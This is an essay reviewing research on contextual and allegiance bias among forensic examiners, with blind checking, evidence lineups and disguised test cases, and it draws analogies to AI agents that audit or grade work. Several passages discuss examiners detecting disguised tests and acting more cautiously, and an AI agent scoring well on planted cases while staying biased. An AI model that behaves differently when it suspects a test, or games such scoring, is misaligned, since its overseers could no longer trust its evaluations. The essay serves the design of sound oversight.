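Bias seems to affect examiners much more when the evidence is ambiguous. In a 1994 experiment, ten polygraph examiners from the Israeli police scored 14 charts that independent raters had found inconclusive. The examiners tended to see deception if told that the suspect had later confessed, and truthfulness if told that someone else had. The same kind of information had no such effect on clear charts. Stewart and Kukucka cite similar results for difficult fingerprints and distorted bite marks. If this carries over to audits, bias should be a bigger problem in judging whether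 a payment was reasonable than in checking whether two totals agree.

The experiment with material most like an AI agent's tested digital forensic examiners, who search computers for traces of what someone did. Criminal Legal News reports that 53 examiners received the same evidence file and scenario but different contextual information, and that they were open to bias.

### The wider literature and the null results

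*Cognitive bias research in forensic science* (Cooper and Meterko, 2020; first published in 2019) is a systematic review of research on forensic examiners. It covers 29 studies in 14 disciplines, as colleagues of Cooper and Meterko explained in a guest post for CSAFE. Eleven of the studies concern fingerprints, and the other 13 disciplines have one to three studies each. Cooper and Meterko judged two studies too flawed to be useful. In the rest, they found evidence of bias from information about the suspect or the crime (nine studies), from the way examiners received comparison samples (four), and from knowledge of an earlier conclusion (four).

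The last of these most closely resembles non-blind verification. Four studies is a small number for a question that matters so much to laboratories and to anyone who asks one AI agent to check another's report.

The review supports the general claim that irrelevant information can sway examiners. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens or how large the effect is, because counting positive studies doesn't measure the size of an effect, and journals are generally more willing to publish positive results. Both reviewers worked for the Innocence Project, a US organization that tries to free wrongly convicted people, so they were not neutral about forensic error.

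Some experiments found no effect. Hall and Player gave experienced fingerprint examiners the same prints as part of either a forgery case or a murder case. Those in the murder group were more likely to say the case had affected them, but the two groups' conclusions did not differ. It seems that examiners can overestimate their own bias as well as underestimate it.

Two more null results come from one group in the Netherlands:

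- Twelve police officers trained in shoe-print examination judged eight pairs of shoes and prints, some of them with a story suggesting that the shoe had made the print. The story made no difference.
- Six firearms examiners judged six pairs of bullets twice, several months apart, once with a biasing story and once without. They changed 10 of their 36 judgments, but the story had no significant effect.

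Kassin and colleagues suggest two explanations. Dutch examiners follow highly standardized procedures, such as adding up numerical scores for features of a shoe print, which may leave less room for bias. Alternatively, the stories may have been too weak, since the researchers apparently didn't check whether the stories created an expectation of guilt. The first explanation would be encouraging for AI audits, because an operator can easily impose a scoring scheme on an agent. But a study of six people is too small to show convincingly whether an effect exists.

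Some psychologists therefore think that the reformers have moved too fast. The Open University's *CSI* criticizes small samples, missing control groups, and studies that never measured accuracy. It argues that examiners swayed by context are not necessarily wrong, and that removing context is premature. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls the idea that context improves accuracy a "persistent counterargument". Thompson answers that if examiners use context, a decision-maker may count the same evidence twice, an objection that doesn't depend on these experiments. But the criticism about accuracy is fair up to a point, because many of the studies show only that examiners changed their answers.

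Practitioners also complain, according to Schreiber Compo (2024), that researchers ask untrained students to examine difficult evidence. In the research on bias, though, 22 of Cooper and Meterko's 29 studies analyzed practitioners or trainees. Three of those 22 also included students. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that directly compared how easily experts and novices are biased. It found that biasing information affected experienced crime-scene investigators and undergraduates equally at a mock crime scene.

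### Suggestions from a machine

Software already suggests answers to forensic examiners. A fingerprint database returns a ranked list of candidates, as it did in the Mayfield case, and face-recognition systems do the same. In an earlier experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, Dror and others shuffled such fingerprint lists before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was.

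Stewart and Kukucka tested the equivalent for faces on 149 American adults, recruited online, who were not professional examiners. Each participant compared a surveillance photograph of a criminal with three candidates that a face-recognition program had supposedly found. None of the three was the criminal. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the photograph on a seven-point scale. The candidate with the highest confidence score received an average rating of 4.2, the middle one 3.6 and the lowest 3.2.

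The machine's scores changed how similar the faces looked but did not affect whom people identified, which is the decision that would lead to an arrest. Of the 110 participants who picked someone, 35% chose the candidate with the top score, 32% the middle one and 34% the lowest, almost exactly what chance would produce.

In the other task, the candidates had short biographies instead of scores. One had supposedly committed similar crimes, one had an alibi because he was in prison when this crime took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. This time the information affected identifications. Among the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the man linked to similar crimes, 26% chose the prisoner, and 23% chose the Coast Guard veteran.

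The two tasks also differed in the race of the faces, so comparing them can't establish that stories sway people more than numbers do. The faces were all white in the score task and all Black in the biography task. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to tell apart. Participants also paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had read, and some may have noticed that a man had been in prison but not when.

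*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of suggestions from a supposed human expert. 195 online participants watched 36 short videos of people walking down a corridor, each followed by a face. For some videos, a statement attributed to a person with exceptional face-recognition ability said that the face did or did not match. When the face matched and the statement said so, participants were more accurate, more confident and faster, as critics of withholding context would predict. Participants who were better at recognizing faces were no less susceptible to the statements, but only one of them qualified as a "super-recognizer", so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

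Curley and colleagues also describe an experiment in which made-up answers from a face-recognition algorithm influenced people who had been asked to disregard them. People who check an AI reviewer's findings may also have trouble disregarding those findings.

### Loyalty to the side that pays

The closest human parallel to a biased agent is an expert witness who favors whoever hired her, which psychologists call allegiance bias. *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice* (Wong, Aharoni and colleagues, 2015) describes the key experiment, by Daniel Murrie and others (2013). Murrie's team hired forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score how dangerous certain offenders were, and misled them about which side they were working for. All of them had the same case files, but those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were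 working for the defense.

In real trials, lawyers choose experts who are likely to agree with them, so experts on opposite sides would disagree even if none of them cared who was paying. Wong and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which doctors hired by people suing over asbestos found signs of exposure far more often than radiologists who did not know about the lawsuits. That gap may partly reflect the lawyers' choice of doctors. The deception in Murrie's experiment rules out this explanation. The researchers decided which side each expert believed was paying, so the belief itself must have affected the scores.

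Clinical psychology graduate students who gave an opinion on a defendant's sanity also leaned toward the side that had supposedly retained them. In an experiment summarized in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, students playing expert witnesses were more likely to find an alleged victim's statement valid if the prosecution had hired them. In another experiment, closer to an internal investigation, people investigated a case of academic misconduct either for one of the two parties or as neutrals. Those working for a party remembered the facts in a way that favored it.

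None of these participants received new evidence from the party that hired them. An AI agent could pick up the same kind of cue from a line in its instructions naming the client. Experiments on models are needed to find out whether it would respond as people do, and the answer may depend on the type of principal, as Wang's results for audit partners and finance chiefs suggest.

### Hiding the hiring side

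The obvious remedy is not to tell experts who hired them. Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation ran the largest test of this. They sent a hypothetical burglary case to members of nine scientific societies and got 580 usable responses. More than half of the respondents said they had served as expert witnesses. The researchers randomly told each expert that they were working for the prosecution or the defense, or didn't specify a side.

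The question was about probability. Ten percent of the people in a building had used a certain stairwell. Recognition software correctly flagged 99% of those who had used it, but also wrongly flagged 11% of those who had not. The software flagged the defendant. How likely is it that he used the stairwell? The answer comes from dividing the correct flags by all flags:

(0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.11) = 0.099 / 0.198 = 50%

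Before anyone told them the answer, 88% of respondents got this wrong. Many answered 10%, apparently repeating the share of people who had used the stairwell. About 30% answered roughly 85% or more, overlooking how many innocent people the software flags.

The researchers also told about half of the respondents in advance that a panel of 12 scientists had unanimously agreed on 50%. The table shows how many percentage points the average answer was from the correct one.

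| Supposed employer | Panel's answer not shown | Panel's answer shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | 32.6 | 28.3 |
| Not stated | 33.6 | 28.9 |
| Prosecution | 34.8 | 33.3 |

Hiding the employer gave no clear advantage. Respondents who didn't know which side they were working for did about as well as the defense's experts. They did slightly better than the prosecution's experts, but that difference was within the range of chance. The prosecution's experts did 3.7 points worse than the defense's, but this difference disappeared when the researchers removed 98 people who had probably misunderstood the question.

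This is a weak test of blinding, for two reasons. First, a sentence in an online questionnaire creates little loyalty to an employer, so there was almost no bias for blinding to remove. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that experiments that actually deceived experts about their work found substantial effects. Second, they recorded how far each answer was from 50% and ignored the direction, so a prosecution expert who said 10% counted as just as wrong as one who said 90%, even though only the 90% answer favors the prosecution. The study can therefore show that one group was less accurate, but it is poorly suited to showing that anyone was partial.

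Showing people the panel's answer after they had given their own helped more, cutting their average error from 34 to 28 points. This is almost the reverse of blind re-examination, because it tells the expert what others have concluded. It worked here because the panel was right. The experiment didn't test what happens when the earlier conclusion is confidently wrong, as it was for the later examiners in the Mayfield case. The panel members also gave their first answers before seeing anyone else's reasoning, and ten of the 12 were correct.

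Wong and colleagues discuss a proposal in which an independent body assigns experts at random and hides who is paying them. The client need not disclose an unfavorable report, so it could commission several blind reports and publish only the most favorable one. This would be expensive with human experts but very cheap with AI agents. An operator who wanted blind runs to be convincing would have to log all of them.

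### Evidence lineups

An examiner usually compares a crime-scene print with one suspect's print, knowing that the police hope for a match. In an evidence lineup, the examiner gets several samples without knowing which one is the suspect's. The others, called fillers, come from people who could not have left the trace.

Placing the suspect's sample in a lineup with fillers, which are samples known to come from other people, can protect innocent suspects and expose examiners' errors. An examiner who has heard that the suspect confessed may be too ready to declare a match, but she doesn't know which sample is the suspect's. Some of her errors will therefore fall on fillers, where they do no harm and can be recognized, because a match with a filler is certainly wrong. Suppose each lineup has one suspect and five fillers that resemble the trace equally well, and a laboratory sees 50 filler matches.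 If mistaken matches are spread evenly, about ten more have fallen on innocent suspects, or fewer if some of the suspects were guilty. A laboratory can't make this estimate from ordinary comparisons, because it usually doesn't know the right answer.

Most of the published case for evidence lineups concerns this logic, and the experimental support seems thin. Gary Wells and others proposed the method in 2013 to control bias and estimate error rates. In 2018 Adele Quigley-McBride and Wells published experiments in *Fillers can help control for contextual bias in forensic comparison tasks*. Cooper and Meterko also saw potential value in using several comparison samples. Stewart and Kukucka recommend fillers for face-recognition searches, where every candidate is a possible suspect and an examiner's mistake looks no different from a success. They suggest using similar-looking people who were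 dead when the crime happened, but they didn't test this.

Lineups also depend on good fillers. Mayfield's print came from a search of a huge database for the closest match, so it would probably have stood out among ordinary fillers. A lineup would fail too if the biasing information pointed to a particular sample, as the biographies did in the face-recognition experiment. In an audit, a lineup might involve giving an agent the records of six suppliers and asking which ones split their bills, without saying which one an informant had accused. The other five would need to be similar businesses that someone had already checked.

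### Does the order of evidence help?

The evidence for sequential unmasking mostly shows that context biases people, and very little of it shows that the procedure makes their conclusions more accurate. The same is true of most remedies for bias. The Innocence Project (2017) surveyed research on bias across the justice system and found that most studies demonstrate the problem and few test a way to reduce it.

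A confession can't influence an examiner's first reading if she hasn't heard it yet, so this protection hardly needs an experiment. The claim that her final conclusion will also be better does need testing, because it depends on how strongly people hold on to a first judgment and whether that judgment was good.

Experiments show that people give extra weight to early information and early judgments. In one study described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict partway through a case, and their final verdicts tended to follow it. In another, students estimated the chance of a military attack from a series of reports. An expert's report supporting the prediction of an attack raised their estimates when it came first.

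Sequential unmasking relies on this stickiness, which can also do harm. Kassin and colleagues describe an experiment by Barbara O'Brien in which people read a police file containing weak evidence against a possible suspect. Those who had to name a likely offender early on then looked for evidence that confirmed their choice and interpreted what they found to fit it. A protocol should probably call for recording observations first ("three payments have no delivery note") and naming a culprit later. Chhabra's AI design, which requires a written hypothesis before the second stage, could produce the same bias if the first batch of files contains little evidence.

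Experts don't agree on the right order either. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* surveyed 52 legal psychologists about a fictional child abuse case with a video of the child's interview, a transcript of it and a statement from the suspect. About 31% would watch the video first, then read the transcript and finally the suspect's statement, which is the order the paper derived from LSU-E. About 37% would read the transcript first and then watch the video. Some of them thought the child's visible emotions might bias them, while those who preferred the video thought it was the most accurate and least biased record.

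Researchers have only recently begun to test sequencing directly. The main study seems to be *Bias is persistent*, by Verena Oberlader and Bruno Verschuere, and its results are discouraging, as the title suggests. Jeff Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who both helped to develop LSU-E, replied in 2025 with a commentary on the benefits of sequencing. One disputed study cannot settle whether sequencing improves final judgments, but it does mean that the procedure should not be described as proven to do so.

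*Bias is persistent* also gives a reason to withhold irrelevant information rather than rely on examiners to ignore it. People usually fail to correct for a biasing belief even when they know about it and want to be fair. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies with 8,474 participants, which found that inadmissible evidence affected jurors' verdicts. This body of evidence is much larger than any on forensic examiners, but it concerns laypeople deciding guilt.

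### Separating facts from opinions

Workplace investigators have a job much like an AI incident reviewer's. *Investigating Workplace Investigators* (MacLean and Schael, 2026) tested a simple procedure on professional investigators and students. Participants read biasing background information and then a witness statement that mixed possible facts with opinions. In one condition they sorted the facts from the opinions before judging the statement, and in the other they did so afterwards.

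People who sorted facts from opinions first mistook fewer opinions for facts, and professionals made fewer such mistakes than students. But the timing of the sorting had no effect on how credible they found the witness or on what they thought had caused the event. The one encouraging sign in their judgments was that professionals who sorted early gave the statement less weight as evidence. Similarly, telling an agent to label each claim as fact or opinion might make its notes tidier without changing its conclusion.

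### Looking for evidence against one's theory

In June 2000 a man attacked two children in a park in the Dutch town of Schiedam and killed one of them. The police focused on Kees B., who had earlier offered a boy in the park money for sex. The surviving child's description did not fit him, and his vehicle's records showed that he could not have arrived in time. A court convicted him anyway, and he was exonerated only after the real killer confessed. In response, the Dutch police adopted a method in which investigators ask what happened before asking who did it, build several scenarios from the evidence, and try to disprove each one.

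*What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) tested the two main ideas separately on 293 current and future German police officers. Their average age was 25, and 71% were still in training. Everyone read a version of the Schiedam case. Half named the most likely suspect, and the other half described two possible scenarios. All then received new evidence that left Kees B. at most seven minutes to commit the crime and escape. Half listed how this evidence supported their earlier analysis, and half listed how it contradicted it.

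The instructions made no difference to judgments of guilt. The average rating for the innocent man was between 42 and 45 in all four groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. The data were about six times more likely if the choice between suspects and scenarios had no effect than if it had one. This is stronger evidence that the instructions had little or no effect than an ordinary non-significant result would be.

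The study's results may not generalize far. It tested brief instructions, whereas the Dutch method guides an investigation over many stages. Every group received some instruction, so there was no untreated group for comparison. The case itself may not have created much bias. In a pilot study with 36 people, the average guilt rating was 51 for Kees B. and 41 for an unknown person, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

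Lenz and colleagues review earlier experiments on similar methods, which had mixed results. O'Brien found that telling people to look for reasons why their theory might be wrong reduced bias, but asking them to think of alternatives did not. Eric Rassin reduced bias with a method based on alternative scenarios, but a later study he co-wrote did not replicate the result. In a test of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the instructions did not affect judgments of guilt, although people told to challenge or explain their decision gave more consideration to evidence of innocence.

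The German officers' instructions did influence what they wanted to do next. Those who had reconstructed scenarios proposed more steps aimed at the evidence and fewer aimed at a particular person, and those who had looked for contradictions proposed more steps that could prove a theory wrong. This could be valuable in a long investigation, where the next step determines what evidence anyone will see. But the finding is shaky, because two people who coded the same proposals agreed only slightly more than half the time, and both effects faded when the researchers analyzed only the 237 participants who had followed their instructions properly.

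## Evidence from working forensic laboratories

Experiments can show that irrelevant information sways examiners, but not how often this happens in ordinary work or how much it costs a laboratory to prevent it. Laboratory records are better evidence of both. The most useful records come from firearms examiners, who compare the microscopic marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. An examiner usually reports an identification (the same gun fired both items), an elimination (different guns fired them) or an inconclusive result.

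### Blind and non-blind checking of real cases

Only one study of firearms examiners has measured how much knowing the first conclusion affects a checker. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, published in January 2020 by Erwin Mattijssen of the Netherlands Forensic Institute and his colleagues, used real casework. According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, blind checkers, who did not know the first conclusion, disagreed with 42.3% of the proposed conclusions, compared with 12.5% for non-blind checkers. That is about a fivefold difference in the odds of disagreement.

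The disagreements were about how strong the evidence was, so the 42% figure doesn't mean that examiners gave opposite answers in almost half of the cases. Two examiners could both believe that one gun had fired two bullets and still disagree about how strongly the marks supported this. The study took place in a working laboratory, so if harder cases went to blind checkers, part of the gap would have appeared anyway. But a difference in difficulty seems unlikely to explain a fivefold gap.

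Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report that the gap was also wider when the first examiner had a higher professional status than the checker, such as permission to testify in court. After the two had compared their views, the odds that an examiner's proposal became the official conclusion were about 2.5 times higher for high-status examiners than for low-status ones. Senior examiners may be better, in which case it is sensible for junior colleagues to defer to them. But a junior examiner who agrees out of deference adds little to the evidence, because she is repeating the senior examiner's judgment.

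These results show that blind checkers are more independent, but not that they are more accurate, because nobody knew which guns had really fired the bullets. A checker who guessed at random would also be independent and would often disagree, without being accurate.

A checker who disagrees with the first examiner more often can catch fewer errors. Suppose the question has two possible answers, the first examiner is right 90% of the time, and the checker's errors are independent of hers. If the checker is also right 90% of the time, they disagree in 18% of cases, and he catches an error in half of those, or 9% of all cases. If he is right only 70% of the time, they disagree in 34% of cases, but he catches an error in only 7% of all cases and disputes a correct answer in the other 27%.

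Fingerprint studies in which the researchers know the correct answers give a better idea of what an independent check would catch. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* looked at cases in which an examiner had wrongly decided that two prints came from different people. It estimated that an independent second examiner would contradict 81% of these errors, leaving 19% uncontradicted. Examiners made this error in 8.8% of the comparisons where the prints matched, so the 19% should have been about 9% if their errors were unrelated. Examiners apparently make some of the same mistakes even when they work separately.

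When the original examiners judged the same prints again months later, they repeated about 30% of their errors, counting only missed matches and not false ones. A different person is thus a better check than the same person on another day, partly because a few error-prone examiners make a disproportionate share of the mistakes, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be more accurate than the examiner who erred. By analogy, this favors having an unrelated model check an AI agent's work rather than a fresh session of the same model.

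### The 2023 firearms test

Collaborative Testing Services, an American company, sells proficiency tests to forensic laboratories. Examiners know they are taking a test, and error rates on the firearms tests are usually 1% or less. The company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier.

In a 2023 test with very different results, each examiner received sample bullets from a known gun and four questioned bullets, and had to say whether the gun had fired any of the four. It had fired none of them. Three came from one other gun. The fourth came from a different type of gun, whose barrel leaves visibly different marks, and 98% of examiners correctly eliminated it. On the three harder bullets, about 280 examiners gave 840 answers. Scurich and Albright calculate that 19.2% of these were false matches. About 48% were inconclusive, and 32% were correct eliminations.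 Twenty-two percent of the examiners made at least one false match.

The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, the main professional body, investigated and found no mix-up in the samples. Several of the examiners it questioned had let expectations or irrelevant information influence them, and some had assumed that at least one bullet had to match. Others had treated a lack of clear differences as positive agreement. One wrongly believed that his laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive results, so he reported whichever definite answer seemed closest.

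Scurich and Albright argue that expectations are probably stronger in real cases. Some police forms contain the request "match these bullets to this gun", and when the national ballistics database finds a possible link, its output includes a note that an examiner must confirm it. The equivalent for an AI agent would be an instruction to confirm a suspected fraud, or a report template with no box for "can't tell".

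The 19% figure is not an error rate for casework. The company says its tests don't establish error rates for the profession, and nobody has shown that these bullets were as difficult as typical ones. The bullets also varied between test kits, even though they came from the same guns. One committee member bought two kits and found that the bullets were marked well enough for a definite answer in only one of them. Everyone who took the test expected a match, so we can't determine how many of the errors that expectation caused.

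The result does show how much an apparent error rate depends on which questions are asked and how the answers are scored. Adding the easy bullet lowers the share of false matches to about 14%, while leaving out the inconclusive answers raises it to more than a third. The company counted inconclusive answers as correct because they were the most common response. Scurich and Albright would prefer examiners to rate their confidence in every judgment, which would show how well each examiner can tell matching bullets from non-matching ones.

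### The case against non-blind verification

One examiner who reported a false match in the 2023 test said that a colleague who knew his conclusion had verified it and agreed without further discussion. Scurich and Albright use this example to argue that laboratories should abandon non-blind verification. They call it "worse than ineffective" because it reinforces errors while giving the impression that two people reached the same answer independently.

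A recent error in Rhode Island fits this description. *Report of Findings RISCL*, a review of the state's crime laboratory, re-examined fifteen cases. In one of them, all three of the laboratory's firearms examiners made misidentifications, either in the original examination or in the verification, and one did so in both. The examiners had concentrated on the few marks that lined up. Scientific American reports that the cartridge cases also had differences, including rounded corners on one and square corners on the other, that should have immediately shown they came from different guns.

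Scurich and Albright are right that a non-blind check shouldn't count as a second opinion, but calling it "worse than ineffective" goes beyond the evidence. Non-blind checkers in the casework study still disputed one conclusion in eight, and some of those objections may have caught real mistakes. Thompson also describes some contrary evidence, an experiment with 46 bloodstain analysts in which other case information affected their interpretations but a colleague's reported opinion did not. Scurich and Albright say nobody has established how well blind verification works either.

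In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, 72% of the American examiners surveyed said that a verifier "rarely" disagreed with them, and 22% said "never". Disagreement would be this rare if examiners were nearly always right, but also if verifiers usually went along with them. Blind checkers disagree much more often, which suggests that deference explains at least part of the low rate.

### How Houston disguises a test

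The Houston Forensic Science Center, which serves the city's police, has mixed planted test cases into its ordinary work since 2015, aiming for about 5% of each section's caseload. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center disguises these cases.

A quality division separate from the testing sections invents a suspect with an online name generator, chooses a real Houston address and gets a genuine incident number from the police system. Police officers let the division submit requests in their names, and the division tells them when it has done so in case an analyst calls with a question. For fingerprint cases, staff volunteers put their own prints into a local database under five false identities. For firearms cases, managers can mark bullets with invisible ultraviolet ink to identify later which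 gun fired each one.

Analysts were good at noticing small irregularities in test cases. They recognized some forms as fake because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hands. Two analysts who sat near each other noticed that their drug samples had almost identical chemical readings. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would normally hold it. One firearms examiner correctly suspected a test because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled that gun.

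By the end of 2018 the laboratory had completed 901 cases under the program. Forty were blind verifications that the examiners knew about. Analysts identified 51 of the other 861, which were disguised, as tests, a rate of about 6%. The rate varied widely between sections. Analysts identified 31 of 284 drug cases and three of 25 firearms cases, but only one of 107 fingerprint comparisons.

Anyone who correctly identifies a test receives a coffee-shop gift card, while a false alarm costs a dollar. The reward helps the laboratory disguise its tests better, but Hundl and colleagues admit that it also made analysts "hyperaware" of the program. Some analysts may have suspected a test but not been confident enough to report it, so the true detection rate could be higher than 6%.

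### What the planted cases found

Hundl and colleagues rated all 901 cases as satisfactory. When results were unexpected, the quality division had made a mistake in preparing the case. In one case, an analyst correctly found methamphetamine in a sample meant to be pure cocaine, which the division had accidentally contaminated. The planted cases still revealed weaknesses in procedure. An analyst extracted only parts of some text messages from a phone, and a supervisor and an analyst overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work. The laboratory changed its procedures after both incidents.

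However, the laboratory also counted inconclusive answers as satisfactory, which is a generous standard. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 firearms cases completed by June 2021. In 529 comparisons where the truth was either a match or a non-match, examiners reported no false matches and no false eliminations, but they called 225 of the comparisons inconclusive.

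The contrast with the 2023 test is clearest for bullets that came from different guns:

| Answer | 2023 test, three harder bullets | Houston planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| False match | 19% | 0% |
| Inconclusive | 48% | 82% |
| Correct elimination | 32% | 18% |

Houston's examiners avoided false matches partly by giving definite conclusions less often. Every Houston result was the agreed conclusion of two examiners, and the laboratory chose some items because they were difficult. The sample is small, with 72 bullet comparisons and 71 cartridge case comparisons in which a false match was possible. Even if all 143 had been independent, a laboratory with a true false-match rate of 2% would have about a one in 18 chance of making no false matches.

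Inconclusive answers were also much more common when the two cartridge cases came from different guns (66% of comparisons) than when they came from the same gun (5%). Neuman and colleagues explain that an elimination has a higher burden of proof, because worn parts or different ammunition can make marks from one gun look different. That may be a good reason for caution, but it means that a true non-match usually fails to clear a suspect, even though a true match usually counts against him, and an error rate of zero does not show this.

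An AI agent could likewise get a perfect score on planted cases and still be biased toward suspicion. It could flag most of the real frauds and answer "can't tell" about most of the innocent transactions without making an outright error. Anyone who plants cases to detect bias should therefore count the uncertain answers separately for guilty and innocent cases.

### Behaving differently under test

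The main reason to disguise tests is that people may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on declared ones.

Three of the 11 firearms examiners at the Houston laboratory recognized some of the planted test cases that were meant to pass as real casework, which made it possible to study how knowing about a test affects examiners' decisions. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports on the resulting 2025 paper by Nicholas Scurich, the laboratory's head Peter Stout, and others. According to the paper, examiners who realized they were being tested were 43.5% more likely to call a comparison inconclusive. Scurich thinks this is direct proof that examiners become more cautious when tested, which would make the low error rates in published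 accuracy studies misleading.

That conclusion is plausible but not secure. Examiners recognized bullets that looked too clean and guns from the laboratory's own collection, so the recognized cases weren't a random sample and may have been harder or easier to compare than the rest. There were also few of them. Max Guyll, a psychologist who studies firearms examination, told Undark that several problems prevent firm conclusions, and the journal that published the paper has opened an investigation into concerns about it. Stout himself says the results might not generalize to the roughly 900 firearms examiners in the United States.

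### After two examiners disagree

Houston also runs about one blind verification a month in its firearms section. In eight of the first 40, the examiners reached different conclusions. They resolved all eight through discussion, so the laboratory never needed a third examiner. This disagreement rate is lower than in Mattijssen's study, but the two laboratories may have counted disagreements differently.

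Discussion can lead examiners to give up a correct answer. In one of Houston's planted cases, the first examiner called a comparison of two bullets inconclusive. The second, who could see that conclusion, correctly thought that the same gun had fired both. After talking it over, they settled on inconclusive. The section's manager defended the joint answer because the bullets were stretched and distorted, and caution may well have been the better policy. But a file that recorded only the final result would not have shown that one examiner had initially been right. The same applies to AI reviewers, but an operator can easily save their separate answers before letting them confer.

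### What adoption costs

Some forensic laboratories already use procedures that critics often call impractical. Thompson's project for the US National Institute of Justice included interviews with 56 laboratory directors and section heads from 11 agencies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Some managers dismissed procedures as unworkable that other laboratories were already using. In some disciplines, withholding case information sped up the work because examiners no longer spent time reading irrelevant details. The time and expense involved don't rule out these procedures, though managers who have adopted them have some reason to speak well of them.

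Few American laboratories had followed their example when Thompson helped survey the members of the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors. Of 488 members, 174 replied, and he presented the results in 2016. Most respondents saw contextual bias as a potential problem but disagreed about the remedy. Some had begun to use procedures such as sequential unmasking, but the majority had not. The survey is ten years old, and the true level of adoption at the time may have been even lower than it found, because managers who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer.

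Blind checking seems to take few extra resources. New Zealand's forensic agency tried its protocol for blind checks of bloodstain interpretations on ten cases. Nicola Osborne and Michael Taylor's *Contextual Information Management* (2018) reports widespread agreement that the protocol had little effect on staffing, cost or examination time. The agency planned to make it standard, and in some cases extended it to shoeprints, damaged fabric and broken objects that fit together. The trial was very small, and Taylor had developed the protocol. It tested whether the procedure was workable, but did not measure whether it improved the conclusions.

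Planted cases are more expensive than ordinary proficiency tests, mainly because of the labor. In 2018, Houston spent about $30,000 on supplies for planted cases, nearly all of it on blood samples with known alcohol levels, and about $28,000 on ordinary proficiency tests. But five people worked on the planted-case program, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff to run one. The laboratory also needs help from the police, who gave Houston access to their computer systems and supplied drugs and guns that they were about to destroy. Houston already had case managers between the police and the analysts, which made it easier to introduce planted cases.

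Blind checks would be even easier to run with AI agents, but realistic planted cases would still take a lot of work, because someone has to invent a consistent set of accounts or logs and establish the correct answer.

### Examiners' confidence in themselves

Another obstacle is that many examiners see no need for these procedures. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, surveyed 403 experienced examiners from 21 countries. Overall, the examiners considered their judgments nearly infallible and had a limited understanding of cognitive bias.

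Forensic examiners' work gives them little reason to doubt themselves. They pass easy proficiency tests, their verifiers rarely object, and nobody tells them the true answer in real cases. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* recounts a courtroom exchange in which a forensic witness said his error rate was zero because the defendant had been convicted in every case in which he had testified. But those juries had heard his testimony, so their verdicts were not independent evidence that he was right.

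This kind of feedback could also mislead the operators of AI agents. If managers usually accept an agent's findings and act on them, a high acceptance rate is very weak evidence that the findings are correct.

### Do examiners need the context?

Some forensic scientists think the whole approach takes too narrow a view of their work. The Sydney Declaration, a statement of principles that a group of them published in 2022, treats forensic science as the study of traces left by past events, and holds that findings depend on context for their meaning. A fingerprint inside a shop's safe, for example, means much more than the same fingerprint on the front door. On this view, a laboratory that limits its scientists to comparing pairs of images wastes their expertise and leaves detectives and lawyers, who know less science, to work out what the findings mean.

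Supporters of this view can also point out that a lack of context causes errors that nobody counts. If an examiner knows too little to suggest a useful test, the test never takes place and no error appears in the statistics. Bias produces a wrong answer that someone may later discover, so comparing the two risks by known errors makes context look more dangerous than it is.

An analyst in Houston recognized that a crowbar was a test because the fingerprints on it were in unnatural places. She would have noticed the same thing if a criminal or a dishonest police officer had planted them. An examiner who received only photographs of the prints could have compared them perfectly and missed the fraud. An AI agent that checks each invoice in isolation might miss forgeries in the same way, since the clue may be that the supplier has no staff or that the goods would not have fitted in the warehouse.

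Much of this is compatible with context management. The position of the prints on the crowbar helps an examiner interpret them, so it is task-relevant, and a competent case manager would pass it on. The case manager can also suggest tests because he knows the whole case. Thompson's project recommends that laboratories keep conclusions drawn from the bloodstains alone separate from any broader reconstruction of the crime. A scientist can then do both kinds of work, as long as readers can tell which conclusions depended on the context.

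Critics also argue that context makes examiners more accurate. Thompson's model of decision thresholds is a good reason to withhold confessions from examiners, but it doesn't cover clues like the crowbar, which help them tell true from false.

The reply therefore depends on the case manager's judgment about what is relevant. If he withholds something important, the examiner won't know to ask for it. No one seems to have measured how often this happens. A laboratory could find out by planting cases whose decisive clue is in the surrounding circumstances, and comparing examiners who receive the full file with examiners who receive the filtered one.

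## Experiments showing partiality in AI reviewers and judges

Researchers can give an AI model the same case with and without a misleading remark and count how often its verdict changes. Nobody could rerun the Mayfield examinations this way to see what the later examiners would have decided without knowing the first conclusion. Experiments on AI models provide direct evidence about AI, although most tested judges that grade other models' work, not agents that audit a company.

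### A false note from an expert

The experiment closest to the Mayfield error is in *Grounded but Not Immune*, which tested four AI judges: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge had to decide whether another AI agent had completed a task, and could use tools to run code, query a database or open the files the agent had left behind. The roughly 980 cases per judge came from five collections of tasks, covering databases, files, web research, terminal work and software repairs. The researchers knew the right answer to every case.

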